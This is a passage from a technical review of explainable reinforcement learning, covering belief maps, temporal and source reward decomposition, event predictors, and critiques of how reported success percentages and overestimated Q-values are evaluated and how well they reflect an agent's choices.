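This agreement holds after every update, and the proof is by induction. At the start, both tables contain only zeros, so the map multiplied by the rewards equals the Q-values. Now suppose they agree before some update. Multiply each term of the map's update rule by the rewards and add up. The old map turns into the old Q-value, the 1 turns into the reward r, and the map of the next state turns into Q(s′, a\*). The result is

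old Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · Q(s′, a\*) − old Q(s, a) ]

which is the Q-learning rule itself, so they still agree after the update.

A belief map is therefore faithful to the agent's values by construction, even when those values are wrong. After that first update in the corridor, the map gives 0.3 expected visits to a step the agent is certain to take. This forecast is far too low, but it correctly reflects how little experience the value is based on.

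The proof holds only if the tables start at zero and every state and action has a fixed reward. If the map starts with random numbers, it may not match the Q-values at first, but it still converges to the correct visit counts. For deep Q-networks, Yau and colleagues train a second network to output the map. Both networks start from random weights, so the first step of the induction fails. The second step also fails, because adjusting a network for one state changes its outputs for others. Yau and colleagues warn that a map from a network could lead people to attribute the wrong intention to an agent and take harmful steps to correct it.

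They tried the method on blackjack, in which a player draws cards to get as close as possible to 21 without going over, or "bust". The reward for a hand varies with the cards, so they added separate end states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing, each with its own fixed reward. They compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed store of past hands. For drawing a card with a hand of 7 against a dealer's 5, the second agent's map gave too much weight to going bust. No single card can take a hand of 7 above 21, so the busts in the map must come from later draws. A simulation can show that this agent stops drawing too early, and the map shows that it does so because it overestimates its chance of going bust.

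In a second test, a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a destination. Early in a trip, the belief map shows several overlapping routes, including the way out and the way back. As the taxi proceeds, only the shortest path remains. In one state, Yau and colleagues subtracted the map of the second-best action from that of the best and found two separate routes of equal value, an example in a learned agent of the ambiguity their theorem describes. In another state, the map showed that the second-best action would leave the taxi where it was. Maps from a deep network were fuzzier but showed similar intentions.

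The simulation and the map also differed for a cart that balances a pole, although nothing was wrong with either. The environment has no randomness, so simulations from the same start always follow the same path. But the agent observes positions and speeds only in coarse steps, so it cannot distinguish many slightly different situations, and its map combines the futures of all of them.

A belief map shows where the agent expects to go, but not exactly when. When γ is below 1, each entry combines the chance of a visit with how soon it comes, just as Q-values do for success. When γ = 1, each entry is the expected number of visits, which equals the probability of a visit only if the agent can visit that state at most once. Chung and colleagues point out that such sums of visits can exceed 1.

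The other limitation is the size of the belief map. The taxi task has 500 states and 6 actions, so its Q-table has 3,000 entries. A full belief map holds 3,000 values for each entry, or 9 million in total. Yau and colleagues consider their method best suited to small problems that are easy to draw. For larger problems, they suggest a map over human concepts, which could explain a chess move as leading to a pinned knight.

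The idea of storing expected discounted visits predates its use in explanation. Peter Dayan introduced it in 1993 as the *successor representation*, which researchers use mainly to help agents adapt when the rewards change. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) still uses it, computing Q-values as expected visits multiplied by rewards, with neural networks that approximate the visits through learned features.

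### Splitting a value by time

Instead of the states ahead, an agent can record when it expects its rewards. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, illustrate this with a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With γ = 0.95, going up has a Q-value of 3.26 and going down 3.52. These numbers look similar, but they come from very different futures:

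| Direction | This step | 1 step later | 2 steps later | 3 steps later | 4 steps later | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both routes earn 4 points before discounting. The drone goes down because the coins come sooner, and an explanation can now say so.

In *temporal reward decomposition*, the network outputs a row of numbers for each action instead of a single Q-value. The first N numbers are the expected discounted rewards for each of the next N steps, and the last is the expected discounted sum of all later rewards. The agent adds up each row and takes the action with the highest sum, so the explanation uses the same numbers that determine the choice.

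Training uses the fact that a reward two steps ahead now will be one step ahead after the next move. Suppose the drone has made its first move down, which earned no reward. For the best next action, a fully trained network outputs 1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0. The training procedure multiplies this row by γ, shifts it one place to the right, puts the reward just received in front and adds the last two numbers together. This gives 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81, the target for the move down. The loss compares each number in the network's output with the corresponding number in the target. Towers and colleagues found that training on the sum alone doesn't produce the correct rows, which is unsurprising, since many rows have the same sum.

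When a task gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the method separates the probability of success from the time it takes. At γ = 0.9, certain success at N = 2 gives the row 0, 0, 0.81, and a 90% chance of success at N = 1 gives 0, 0.81, 0. Dividing each number by γ once for each step ahead recovers the true probabilities, 1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second.

An entry can be read as a probability in this way only if the reward at each step is either zero or one fixed amount. Towers and colleagues apply this reading to Atari video games, where training clips every reward to between −1 and 1. In a game with both gains and penalties, an entry of 0 could mean that neither will occur or that a gain and a penalty are equally likely. Clipping also hides the size of a reward, so the agent's 80% chance of "a reward" in *Space Invaders* could refer to a ship worth few points or one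 worth many.

In one scene from *Space Invaders*, the agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps. It gave high probabilities to the first two, 6 and 15 steps ahead, but spread the fourth over steps 30 to 40. Such a spread is ambiguous because each probability describes a single step and not how the steps depend on each other. Probabilities of 0.5 at two neighbouring steps could mean one certain reward with uncertain timing, or an even chance of two rewards or none.

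The rows also support contrastive explanations. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game, Towers and colleagues subtracted the row for firing from the row for doing nothing. The difference had an early spike in favour of firing and a later one in favour of waiting, and was close to zero after that. If the agent didn't fire now, it would probably fire a moment later and receive the same reward with a slight delay.

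Towers and colleagues used published Atari agents as teachers and trained new networks to imitate them, first on a million stored steps and then on four million steps of play. In one run with 25 separate steps in the row, the new agents outscored their teachers in *Breakout* (399 to 387), *Space Invaders* (1,444 to 1,324) and *Ms. Pac-Man* (2,756 to 2,433). Training was about 10% slower, at 248 steps per second instead of 274, partly because it required running the teacher too.

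These results show that the additional outputs don't have to harm performance, but they don't explain the original agents. Although the new agent's Q-values came close to the teacher's, its scores differ and it may choose differently in a particular scene, so its rows explain only its own choices.

The final number in each row is a larger weakness than the short drone example suggests. The Atari agents used γ = 0.99, and Towers and colleagues gave them 40 separate steps in most of their illustrations. If rewards arrive at a steady rate and the game goes on indefinitely, 67% of the Q-value comes from rewards after those 40 steps, and the row doesn't show when those rewards arrive. Grouping several steps into one entry lets the row cover more steps without a larger network, but makes the timing less precise.

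### Splitting a value by source

A designer's reward is often a sum of parts, such as a reward for progress towards a goal and penalties for crashing and using fuel. *Reward decomposition* keeps a separate Q-value for each part. For the drone, going up would have Q-values of 3.26 for treasure and 0 for coins, while going down would have 0 for treasure and 3.52 for coins. These values show which reward the drone is pursuing but not when it will get it. In a task with a single reward for success, there is nothing to split, so the method adds no information about how likely success is or how long it will take.

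In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, adapted this idea from work on faster learning and showed that the choice of update rule decides whether the parts mean anything. Their rule first adds up the parts to find the best next action overall, a\*, and then updates every part c with that same action:

new Q_c(s, a) = old Q_c(s, a) + α · [ r_c + γ · Q_c(s′, a\*) − old Q_c(s, a) ]

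They prove that with tables, each part converges to the correct value for the optimal policy.

An earlier method, the Hybrid Reward Architecture, instead calculates each part's value as if the agent's next action will be the best one for that part. In a small grid world with gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster, Juozapaitis and colleagues found an agent of this type standing directly below the treasure and walking into a wall until the episode ended. The separate values showed why. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode. For any other move, the value for gold was calculated as if the agent would then go back for the gold, and the value for treasure as if it could still take the treasure. Their sum therefore overestimated every move except the right one.

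This agent acted on its values, and a chart would have reported them correctly. The chart would still have misled anyone who read it as a forecast, because the parts described different futures and the agent pursued neither. Juozapaitis and colleagues measured the error by computing the exact values for each agent's current policy. Agents that used their rule, or a SARSA version of it, ended up with almost exactly the right values, while the error of the Hybrid Reward Architecture stayed large. The researchers caution that the SARSA version can also mislead, because its values describe an agent that is still exploring.

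A contrastive explanation subtracts the parts for one action from those for another. When there are many parts, a *minimal sufficient explanation* includes only the most important ones. Suppose a delivery robot prefers east to west, with differences of +5 for progress, +3 for safety, +1 for battery and −6 for noise. Progress and safety, which total 8, are the smallest set of advantages that outweighs the noise. The explanation leaves out battery but includes noise, which shows why progress alone is not enough.

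Reward decomposition has been most useful for finding faults. In *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft, Juozapaitis and colleagues split the reward into eight parts, four of which were guiding rewards for things like low speed and closeness to the landing pad. Even just above the pad, where avoiding a crash should matter most, the guiding rewards for speed and distance almost entirely determined the agent's choice of action. The agent still landed safely, but a percentage computed from its total Q-value would have mostly reflected those guiding rewards rather than the chance of a safe landing. In another agent, parts that could only be penalties had large positive values. These impossible values, which a single total would have hidden, exposed a problem with the algorithm that adjusted the network's weights.

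Juozapaitis and colleagues intended their charts for experts, and *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* covers a test with other users.

### Predicting events for a finished policy

People usually want to know about events rather than rewards, such as whether a taxi will stop for fuel. Ruggeri and colleagues' method, *temporal policy decomposition*, takes a finished policy and trains separate predictors of rewards or events at each future step. For an event, the training target is 1 if the event occurs at that step and 0 otherwise, so the predictor outputs a probability.

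The predictors first learn expected totals. The total over one step is what happens immediately. The total over h steps is what happens immediately plus the total over h − 1 steps from the next state, where the finished policy chooses the next action. Subtracting the total over h − 1 steps from the total over h steps gives the figure for step h alone. If a taxi has a 40% chance of dropping off its passenger within nine steps and a 70% chance within ten, the chance of a drop-off at exactly the tenth step is 30%. The method can also be used to answer contrastive questions, because the first action can be any action, including one the policy would never take.

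Ruggeri and colleagues tested it on a version of the taxi task with a fuel tank and traffic. Every attempt to move uses one unit of fuel, and one in ten fails because the taxi is stuck. With 10 units of fuel, the predictors gave a high chance of picking up the passenger at step 4 or 5 and dropping them off at step 9 or 10, without refuelling. With 9 units, they predicted a stop for fuel first, a pick-up from about step 18 and a drop-off from about step 23. The two explanations show that the policy switches to refuelling first between 10 and 9 units of fuel, which neither Q-value would reveal.

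They also show a risk. In another state, the policy preferred to drive south, straight to the passenger, despite a roughly 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. Driving east meant refuelling first. Comparing the expected rewards step by step showed that the risk of running out was eventually similar for both routes, and that east was worse because the trip was longer and had additional costs.

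The predictions were accurate on average. For drop-offs, they typically differed from exact calculations by about 1.4 percentage points for the actions the policy chose. But the largest drop-off errors, averaged over ten runs, were 12 points for chosen actions and 44 for the others. For moving, the largest errors were 28 and 78 points. Ruggeri and colleagues call the explanations reliable, which is fair for most states. Contrastive explanations need more caution because they rely on predictions for actions the policy didn't choose, where the worst errors occurred.

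The predictors also needed a lot of training to become accurate. Each trained for 5 million steps, ten times as many as the policy, and predicted only 30 steps ahead. During training, the taxi took some actions at random, which is harmless in simulation but may be unsafe in a real vehicle.

### What each method answers and costs

| Method | What it adds to a Q-value | Main cost | Use on a finished agent |
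|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | A likely path of states and rewards | A model of the environment, and computing time for each question | Yes |
| Belief map | The states behind the value | A map of all states for every state and action | No, if it must match the Q-values exactly |
| Temporal reward decomposition | When rewards should arrive | A larger output; about 10% slower retraining on Atari | Only by training an imitator |
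| Reward decomposition | Which kinds of reward count | One value per kind of reward | No, the agent learns the parts during training |
| Temporal policy decomposition | When rewards and events should occur | Millions of further steps for each predictor | Yes |

The two methods that work on a finished agent without changing it also both describe what the policy will bring about, without examining the agent's value estimates. In the blocked corridor example, a predictor trained after the boxes arrived would give the robot's true chance of reaching the dock. A belief map from the original training would still lead through the corridor to the dock, which would be faithful to the agent's values because they were learned before the corridor was blocked. Someone deciding whether to send the robot needs the predictor, while an engineer looking for the cause of its poor choices needs the map. A disagreement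 between the two would suggest that the value estimates are outdated.

Several of these methods can be combined. A value can be split by time and by source at once, and when every event has a fixed reward, Ruggeri and colleagues can rebuild the expected rewards from the predicted events. Saulières lists a 2023 method that applies reward decomposition to an agent with a hierarchy of policies, to explain both its overall strategy and its individual actions.

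*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to match a user's question to an explanation method. With GPT-4.1, the matching succeeded for 96.7% of questions. The test case is an actor-critic agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks. One language model rewrites the reward code to return the reward in separate parts, and a simulation then shows when the agent will receive each part. Users can also ask what would happen if the agent acted more cautiously, or if a simple on-off switch replaced it.

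Kim and colleagues chose simulation to avoid retraining the agent. They count temporal policy decomposition among the methods that require retraining, although it only trains separate predictors and leaves the agent unchanged. They also describe their charts as a decomposition of the agent's Q-value, but the numbers come from simulated rewards, not from the critic, so the charts would not show whether the critic had learned a wrong value.

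## Experiments comparing reported chances with actual success

The algebra shows that the logarithmic transformation badly misreports some chances of success, but such cases could be rare in practice. Between 2019 and 2022, Cruz and co-authors tested success percentages on simulated robots and video games. In one task, they compared the transformation with two methods that don't use Q-values: counting past successes and learning the chance of success directly.

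### Counting past successes

The *counted success rate* of an action in a given state is the share of its past uses there that belonged to a successful episode. Cruz, Dazeley and Vamplew introduced it in *Memory-Based Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The software counts how often the agent takes each action in each state. It also lists every state and action of the current episode, and if the episode ends at the goal, it adds one to the success count for each entry on the list. A robot that has gone left from a room 40 times, 30 of them in successful episodes, reports a 75% chance of success for going left from that room.

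Counting ignores rewards, so it works even when Q-values are negative. For the twelve-square grid in the 73.6% example, Cruz lists Q-values of −0.181 for moving down, −0.411 for moving right and −0.998 for each of the other two moves. Counting gives success rates of 73.6% for moving down, 65.6% for moving right and zero for the other two.

The procedure published by Cruz and colleagues stores two counts for each state-action pair, plus one list that it restarts every episode. A task with 500 states and 6 actions therefore needs 6,000 counts, however long training lasts. Cruz and colleagues instead calculate the memory requirement as the number of states times the number of actions, the average episode length and the number of episodes, and conclude that the method doesn't suit large tasks. That formula would apply if the procedure kept every list. The main obstacle in large tasks is that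 situations rarely repeat. A robot with a camera may never receive exactly the same image twice, in which case almost every count is zero or one.

Success rates found by counting also reflect how the agent behaved while it was learning. Muñoz, Portugal and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario*, used counting in a task where a spaceship on a grid of 100 squares has to escape from a corner with black holes around it, fetch a shield and fly into a wormhole. They trained the agent with an exploration rate of 0.7, which by the usual convention means it moved at random 70% of the time.

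One square on their map lies directly above the exit from the corner and has a black hole on either side. A ship that has learned the right move there makes it only 47.5% of the time, 30% by choosing it and 17.5% through random exploration. It flies into a black hole 35% of the time. Otherwise it moves back up and may try again, which raises its chance of escape to about 55%. A 55% success rate counted during training would be correct for those runs but much too low for the trained ship, which would escape every time once it stopped exploring.

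### Learning the chance of success

A *learned success value* comes from a second table, which the agent updates alongside its Q-values. Writing L for an entry in this table, the rule of Cruz and colleagues is

new L(s, a) = old L(s, a) + α · [ φ + L(s′, a′) − old L(s, a) ]

where φ is a success flag, equal to 1 if this step completes the task and 0 otherwise, and a′ is the action the agent takes next. At the end of an episode there is no next action, so that term is zero. This is the SARSA rule with the flag in place of the reward and with γ = 1. An episode can raise the flag at most once, so the expected total is the probability of success.

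With α = 0.3, the value Cruz and colleagues use, the entry for a step that always reaches the goal rises from 0 to 0.3, 0.51 and 0.66 over the first three successes, and passes 0.99 after 13. Early reports are therefore too low even when success is certain. When success is uncertain, the entry never settles, because the latest outcome always makes up 30% of the estimate. The estimate is about as reliable as an average of the last six outcomes. For a final move that succeeds 90% of the time, the reported chance fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. A learning rate that shrinks over time would prevent this.

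The extra memory is one more table of the same size as the Q-table, or a second network in tasks too large for tables. This lets designers use whatever rewards help the agent learn, including guiding rewards and penalties, because these don't affect the success flag.

### The six-room comparison

Cruz and colleagues compared all three methods in their simulated navigation task. A robot starts in room 0 and has to reach a table in room 5. Two mirror-image routes lead there, each through two rooms, and each of those rooms has an exit that ends the episode in failure. In every room the robot can take the left door, take the right door or stay. They trained 20 agents for 300 episodes with SARSA. The agents chose actions at random but favoured those with higher Q-values. In a second version of the task, one move in ten took the robot somewhere other than intended.

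After 50 episodes, the counted success rates for the first move were 48.09% for left, 70.46% for right and 64.24% for staying. In the random version they were 68.99%, 51.02% and 58.65%. By episode 300, the three moves had similar rates within each version.

The two routes are equally good, so the 22-point gap after 50 episodes doesn't reflect a difference between them. Cruz and colleagues attribute the early preference in the random version to which route the agents happened to explore first. A robot that says "I went right because it had the highest chance of success" at this stage may be accurately describing its own estimates, since it knows the right-hand route better, but a listener would be wrong to conclude that the left-hand route is more dangerous.

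Cruz and colleagues compared the methods by treating the counted rate as the truth and computing the *mean squared error* of each of the others, which is the average squared gap between its curve and the counted one over training. As a control, they used the counted rates with 20% random noise.

| Version and first move | Learned success value | Logarithmic transformation | Noisy control |
|---|---|---|---|
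| Deterministic, left | 0.0117 | 0.0095 | 0.0187 |
| Deterministic, right | 0.0110 | 0.0065 | 0.0245 |
| Deterministic, stay | 0.0178 | 0.0083 | 0.0226 |
| Random, left | 0.0153 | 0.0058 | 0.0271 |
| Random, right | 0.0171 | 0.0068 | 0.0166 |
| Random, stay | 0.0161 | 0.0045 | 0.0218 |

The square roots of these figures give typical errors of 10 to 13 percentage points for the learned success value, 7 to 10 for the formula and 13 to 16 for the control. The formula came closest to the counted rate in every row. For the right door in the random version, even the noisy control came slightly closer than the learned success value. Cruz and colleagues conclude that both methods are plausible replacements for counting, and that the formula needs the fewest resources.

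### Problems with the comparison

The counted rate is a poor benchmark for reported chances of success because it includes attempts from before the agent had learned the task. Suppose a robot fails in its first 50 episodes and then succeeds in 90% of the next 250. Its counted rate at the end is 75%, although its chance of success is now 90%. Measured against the counted rate, a method that correctly reports 90% would have an error of 15 percentage points, while one that wrongly reports 75% would have no error.

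In the random version, the learned success values ended up slightly above the counted rates, which may be because the counts still include early failures. Cruz and colleagues attribute the difference to the discount factor of 1, which they think makes the agent more far-sighted. That explanation is less likely, because with γ = 1 a correct learned value equals the chance of success under the current policy.

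The formula also had an advantage because Cruz and colleagues had shaped it to fit the curves of the other two methods. Its good fit shows that they chose suitable constants for this task, but not that the same constants work elsewhere.

The reported correlations are also high between the three methods and lower for the noisy control. But all the curves start near zero and rise as the agents learn, and any two such curves correlate strongly. For example, two curves might level off towards 100%, one twice as fast as the other. After 50 episodes, one has reached 63% and the other 39%, yet their correlation over 300 episodes is still 0.96. The noisy control correlates less because it jumps up and down, as any noisy estimate would, even one that was right on average.

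On this task, a method that measures distance would give similar results to one that measures risk. The shortest route takes three moves, so a good first move has a Q-value of 0.81 for a perfect robot. The learned values were a little above 0.6, and the formula converts 0.6 to 89%. The learned success values in the deterministic version were also close to 90%, because the robots kept exploring instead of always taking their best action, which would never have failed there. With the average Q-values published for room 1 in the random version, the robots' selection rule picks the exit door 3% to 6% of the time. The formula gives about 90% because the table is three moves away, while the robot succeeds about 90% of the time because it occasionally walks out of the exit. If the route had been 21 moves long and had no exits, a perfect robot would always have arrived, but the formula would have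 given 54%.

Cruz and colleagues give results for one truly risky move, in an appendix. In room 1, the left door is the exit. In the random version, a robot that tries to leave through it does so 90% of the time, so its chance of still reaching the table cannot exceed 10%. The three methods estimated this chance at 4.76% (counting), 14.60% (learned success value) and 22.67% (formula), so the last two were too high. The learned value may be too high by chance, since it depends mostly on a few recent outcomes and trained robots rarely try this door. The formula's error is expected, because it overstates nearly every small chance. For the right door, which leads towards the table, the three estimates were much closer, at 86.91%, 93.75% and 85.93%.

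The Q-value behind the 22.67% is also odd. With the stated penalty of 1 for leaving, a move that ends in the exit nine times out of ten should have a Q-value of about −0.8. The published average is +0.12, which is closer to the value expected if leaving carried no penalty. If the value had been −0.8, the formula could not have produced a percentage.

### A test that separates distance from risk

A fair test would measure a trained agent's chance of success. The researchers would fix its policy, place the robot in a chosen state, make it take a chosen action, and then let it follow the policy until it succeeded or failed. After 1,000 repetitions, the share of successes is usually within 3 percentage points of the true chance. They would do this for many states and actions, including actions the robot would not choose itself. They would also test each agent separately, because averages over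 20 agents can hide large errors in opposite directions.

The tasks should vary distance and risk independently. The simplest design has a short and a long route that always succeed, and a short and a long route that succeed half the time. If the short routes have n = 2, the long ones n = 20 and γ = 0.9, the formula gives 95% for the short route that always succeeds and 80% for the short route that succeeds half the time. For the corresponding long routes, it gives 54% and 39%. The actual chances are 100% and 50% at both lengths. A fully trained success value should match the actual chance on all four routes if its learning rate is small enough.

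The test should also include two simple baselines, Q/R and the agent's overall success rate repeated for every action. A method that predicts success no better than the overall rate adds nothing to a contrastive explanation. Sorting the results by reported chance would show whether the reports are calibrated.

### Percentages from deep networks

The later experiments use neural networks, and most of them present percentages without measuring the success that the percentages should predict.

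Cruz and colleagues trained ten simulated robot arms to sort six objects onto two tables using camera images. After 300 episodes, their example explanation gives grabbing an object a 59% chance of leading to everything being sorted correctly, compared with 38% for moving left. They don't report how often the arms actually sorted everything correctly.

The network's design casts doubt on both figures. Cruz and colleagues write that it ends in a softmax function, which turns the four outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1. Such outputs can rank the actions, but they can't represent returns, which reach 3 in this task. Before training, each output would be about 0.25. With R = 3, the formula turns this into 46%, so an arm that has learned nothing would report an almost even chance of sorting all six objects. Even the largest possible output, 1, would give only 76%. The published Q-values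 for grabbing are consistent with softmax outputs, running from 0.25 to 0.45 during training.

Moving left is also unlikely to lower the chance of success by 21 points. An arm that moves left with nothing in its grip can move back and grab the object with only a short delay. Whenever an agent can undo a poor move, the true chances of success for good and poor moves will be nearly the same. An accurate contrastive explanation would then have to refer to the delay.

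For the *Space Invaders* agents of Ayala and colleagues, the formula turned Q-values of about 7 into chances of success of 67.8% to 68.8%. Apart from the doubt about whether R should be 30 or 200, the units are a problem. Shooting down the swarm earns 630 points, yet a Q-value of 7 is less than the points for two of the lowest-scoring ships. Discounting alone is unlikely to shrink the total so much. It is more likely that training clipped every reward to at most 1, as is usual for Atari agents. In that case R should be 1, and the formula gives 142%, which it then cuts to 100% for every action. That happens to be correct for agents that always destroy the swarm, but it leaves no differences between actions to compare.

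Schroeter and colleagues trained five agents to fly a simulated drone to a mailbox at a random spot in a 40-by-40-metre square. Each agent receives its position and its distance from the mailbox, but not the direction. It gets a reward of 100 for finding the mailbox and 1 for every move that brings it closer. It loses 1 for every move away, 0.1 for every step, and 100 for trying to leave the square or using up its 150 steps.

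Some of the resulting Q-values are negative, so Schroeter and colleagues rescale them before applying the formula. Apart from a tiny constant that should keep the result above zero, their rule is

rescaled Q = R · (Q − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

where the lowest and highest values are those observed for any action in that state. When the formula divides the rescaled value by R, the R cancels. The percentage then depends only on where the Q-value lies within the observed range. The top of the range always becomes 100%, the midpoint 85%, and a value a tenth of the way up 50%.

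Near the bottom-right corner, the example explanation gives moving left a 97% chance of success and moving right 88%. Converting these back gives Q-values 87% and 58% of the way up the range. The stated chances don't depend on how often the drone finds the mailbox. Each move covers only one metre, so a wrong one wastes about two of the 150 steps, and the true chances are probably almost equal.

Rescaling also hides an agent's failure to learn the task. Suppose an agent never learns to find the mailbox, and its Q-values in some state have all been between −100 and −95. An action worth −95.5 is 90% of the way up that range, which the method converts to a reported 98% chance of success. Schroeter and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and leave it to future work.

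The percentage can even rise when nothing has improved. If the observed values range from −10 to 10, an action worth 0 gets 85%. If a single crash then lowers another action's value to −100, the first action's percentage rises to 98%.

In a second version of the task, a new mailbox appears whenever the drone finds one, so the search never ends. The researchers report 95% for moving right from the top-left corner and 86% for moving forward. Since this version has no final goal, it is unclear what event the percentages refer to. They could be tested if success were defined as, for example, finding the next mailbox within 50 steps.

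Learned success values have also been hard to transfer to neural networks. In *Analysis of Explainable Goal-Driven Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous Simulated Environment*, the researchers trained a second network for their racing game with the success flag and γ = 1, but its output stayed at 0.6 throughout training. They then replaced the flag with the ordinary reward and restored the discount factor, with a final function keeping the output between 0 and 1. After 500 episodes, this network gave an average of 75%, and the logarithmic transformation gave 62%.

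The 75% is no longer a learned chance of success. On a track of 300 tiles, each new tile earns more than 3 points, so the second network trains towards targets its output can never reach. Its update rule also uses the next action with the highest output from this network, although the car chooses its actions by Q-value. The researchers did not compare either percentage with the share of laps the car completed.

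In the experiment, the second network raised total memory use from 48.48 to 51.66 gigabytes, or about 7%, and made no significant difference to processor use. Saving resources is therefore a weak reason to prefer the formula, at least in that game.

### How far learned values exceed actual returns

Even a perfect conversion from Q-values to chances of success would give wrong results if the Q-values were wrong. Q-learning tends to overestimate them because it takes the maximum of several uncertain estimates. The sorting arm, the drone and the racing car all used the standard deep Q-network, which has the same problem.

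The bias affects contrastive explanations in particular. Suppose two doors each lead to success half the time, and the estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. The agent takes the door with the higher estimate. That estimate averages 55%, and the other averages 45%. The agent would therefore report an average advantage of 10 points for its choice when there is none.

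*Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt's 2010 paper introducing a method to reduce overestimation, gives one of the most extreme examples of the problem. An agent can place any of 170 one-dollar bets at roulette or walk away, which earns nothing. Nearly every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, so walking away is best. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, Q-learning's estimates for the bets were all between $22.63 and $22.67. With a learning rate that shrank more slowly, they were still between $9.58 and $9.64. Each update to a bet's value includes the highest of the 170 noisy values, so the errors compound.

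Double Q-learning keeps two tables, A and B, and uses each experience to update only one of them, chosen at random. When it updates A, the rule is

new A(s, a) = old A(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · B(s′, a\*) − old A(s, a) ]

where a\* is the best next action according to A. The two tables learn from different experiences, so an action that looks good in A by luck will usually not look equally good in B. With the two doors, B's estimate for the door that A prefers is 50% on average, which is correct. In the roulette task, double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster.

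Double Q-learning can also underestimate the chance of success. If the doors lead to success 60% and 50% of the time and the errors are the same as before, A picks the worse door a quarter of the time. B's estimate for A's choice then averages 57.5%, below the better door's true 60%. Ordinary Q-learning's estimate would average 62.5%.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) measured bias in the value estimates of deep Q-networks trained on six Atari games. It compared the average estimates with the discounted returns that the trained agents earned. The estimates were consistently too high, and in two games they were so extreme that the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale. In those two games, the agents' scores fell when the overestimation began. The researchers' variant, Double DQN, uses the current network to choose the next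 action and an older, frozen copy to estimate that action's value. Its estimates were much closer to the real returns.

If all of an agent's value estimates were too high by the same amount, it would still choose the same actions. Even perfect play is therefore not evidence that the agent's reported chances of success are correct.

The effect of overestimation on a percentage depends on the conversion. If every Q-value is twice as high as it should be, Q/R doubles, while the logarithmic transformation rises by only 15 points. The logarithmic transformation is also less sensitive to real differences in risk, for the same reason. The learned success values in the six-room task avoid this bias because their update uses the action the robot takes next instead of the highest-valued action.

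Double DQN reduces overestimation but doesn't eliminate it. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited*, tested it on 57 Atari games with five training runs each. They regularly let the agent play 125,000 steps with almost no exploration, and compared the predicted value of every action taken in a completed episode with the discounted return that followed. Double DQN still overestimated returns in most games. Its two networks are copies of the same network from different points in training, so they make similar errors.

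Nagarajan and colleagues then trained two sets of values that learn from each other, as in the original method. When the two shared all layers except the last, overestimation was slightly lower than with Double DQN. When they were separate networks, the agents mostly underestimated their returns. Both versions scored higher than Double DQN overall.

Their procedure is close to the test needed for success percentages, and it shows that such a test is practical for large networks. However, the average difference between predictions and outcomes can be zero even when values are too high in some states and too low in others, so researchers would also have to compare the two separately at each level of predicted value. The procedure also checks almost only actions that the agent prefers. When an agent explains that left is better than right, it has seldom tested its value for right in recent play,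 and researchers would have to force it to go right to find out whether that value is correct.

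## Whether the reported values are what drives the choice

A robot can report its chances of success correctly and still give the wrong reason for its action. "I went left because left gives an 85% chance of success" implies that the robot would have acted differently if its estimates had been different. Whether that is true depends on how the robot chooses its actions.

### Agents that take the highest value

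Q-values drive the choice of an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value. If another action's Q-value becomes the highest, the agent switches to that action. A conversion that preserves the order of the Q-values, such as the logarithmic transformation, therefore ranks the chosen action first even when its percentages are wrong.

Clipping can give actions with different Q-values the same reported chance of success. With R = 1, the transformation turns every Q-value of 0.01 or less into 0%. Suppose a robot with γ = 0.9 is certain to reach its goal through either of two doors, with 50 more steps after the left door and 52 after the right. The Q-values are 0.0052 and 0.0042, so the robot goes left, but the explanation gives both doors a 0% chance of success and no reason to prefer one. Ties also occur at the top of the scale if the agent overestimates its values, since Q-values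 of 1.05 and 1.20 both become 100%.

Schroeter and colleagues rescale the values before applying the transformation. This avoids most of these ties and keeps the order, because no rescaled value exceeds R and only those in the lowest hundredth of the observed range still become 0%.

Learned success values have a different problem because, as Cruz and colleagues note, the Q-values drive the policy and the success values only serve to explain it. The two can rank actions differently. In the earlier example with γ = 0.8, the agent prefers a quick option that succeeds 80% of the time to a cautious one that always succeeds. Perfectly learned success values would be 80% for the option it took and 100% for the one it rejected. Those values are accurate but can't be the reason for the choice, so a correct explanation would have to mention speed.

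### Agents that choose at random, weighted by value

The robots in the six-room task don't always take the action with the highest value. They use the *softmax* rule, which draws an action at random with probability

P(a) = exp(Q(s, a) / τ) / sum of exp(Q(s, b) / τ) over all actions b

The temperature, τ, sets how random the choice is, and Cruz and colleagues used 0.25. Suppose a robot has two actions with Q-values of 0.744 (from a real-robot demonstration by Cruz and colleagues) and 0.621 (from their 2022 paper). Dividing each value by 0.25 and exponentiating gives 19.6 and 12.0, so the robot takes the first action 62% of the time and the lower-valued one 38% of the time.

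When the robot takes the worse action, the transformation produces an explanation like "I went left, which has a 90% chance, and not right, which has a 94% chance". The robot went left only because of the random draw, since its values made left the less likely choice. With a third action that is also worth 0.621, the robot would take the best action 45% of the time, so it would choose an action it ranks lower more than half the time.

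Preserving the order of the Q-values is also not enough for such an agent, because softmax uses the size of the gap between them. Q-values of 0.223 and 0.100 have the same gap as 0.744 and 0.621, so both pairs give odds of 62 to 38. But the transformation converts the first pair to 67% and 50% and the second to 94% and 90%. Conversely, doubling every reward leaves the percentages unchanged, because R doubles too, but the robot then takes the worse action only 27% of the time instead of 38%. To explain its behaviour fully, the robot would have to report how likely it was to choose each action as well as how likely each was to succeed.

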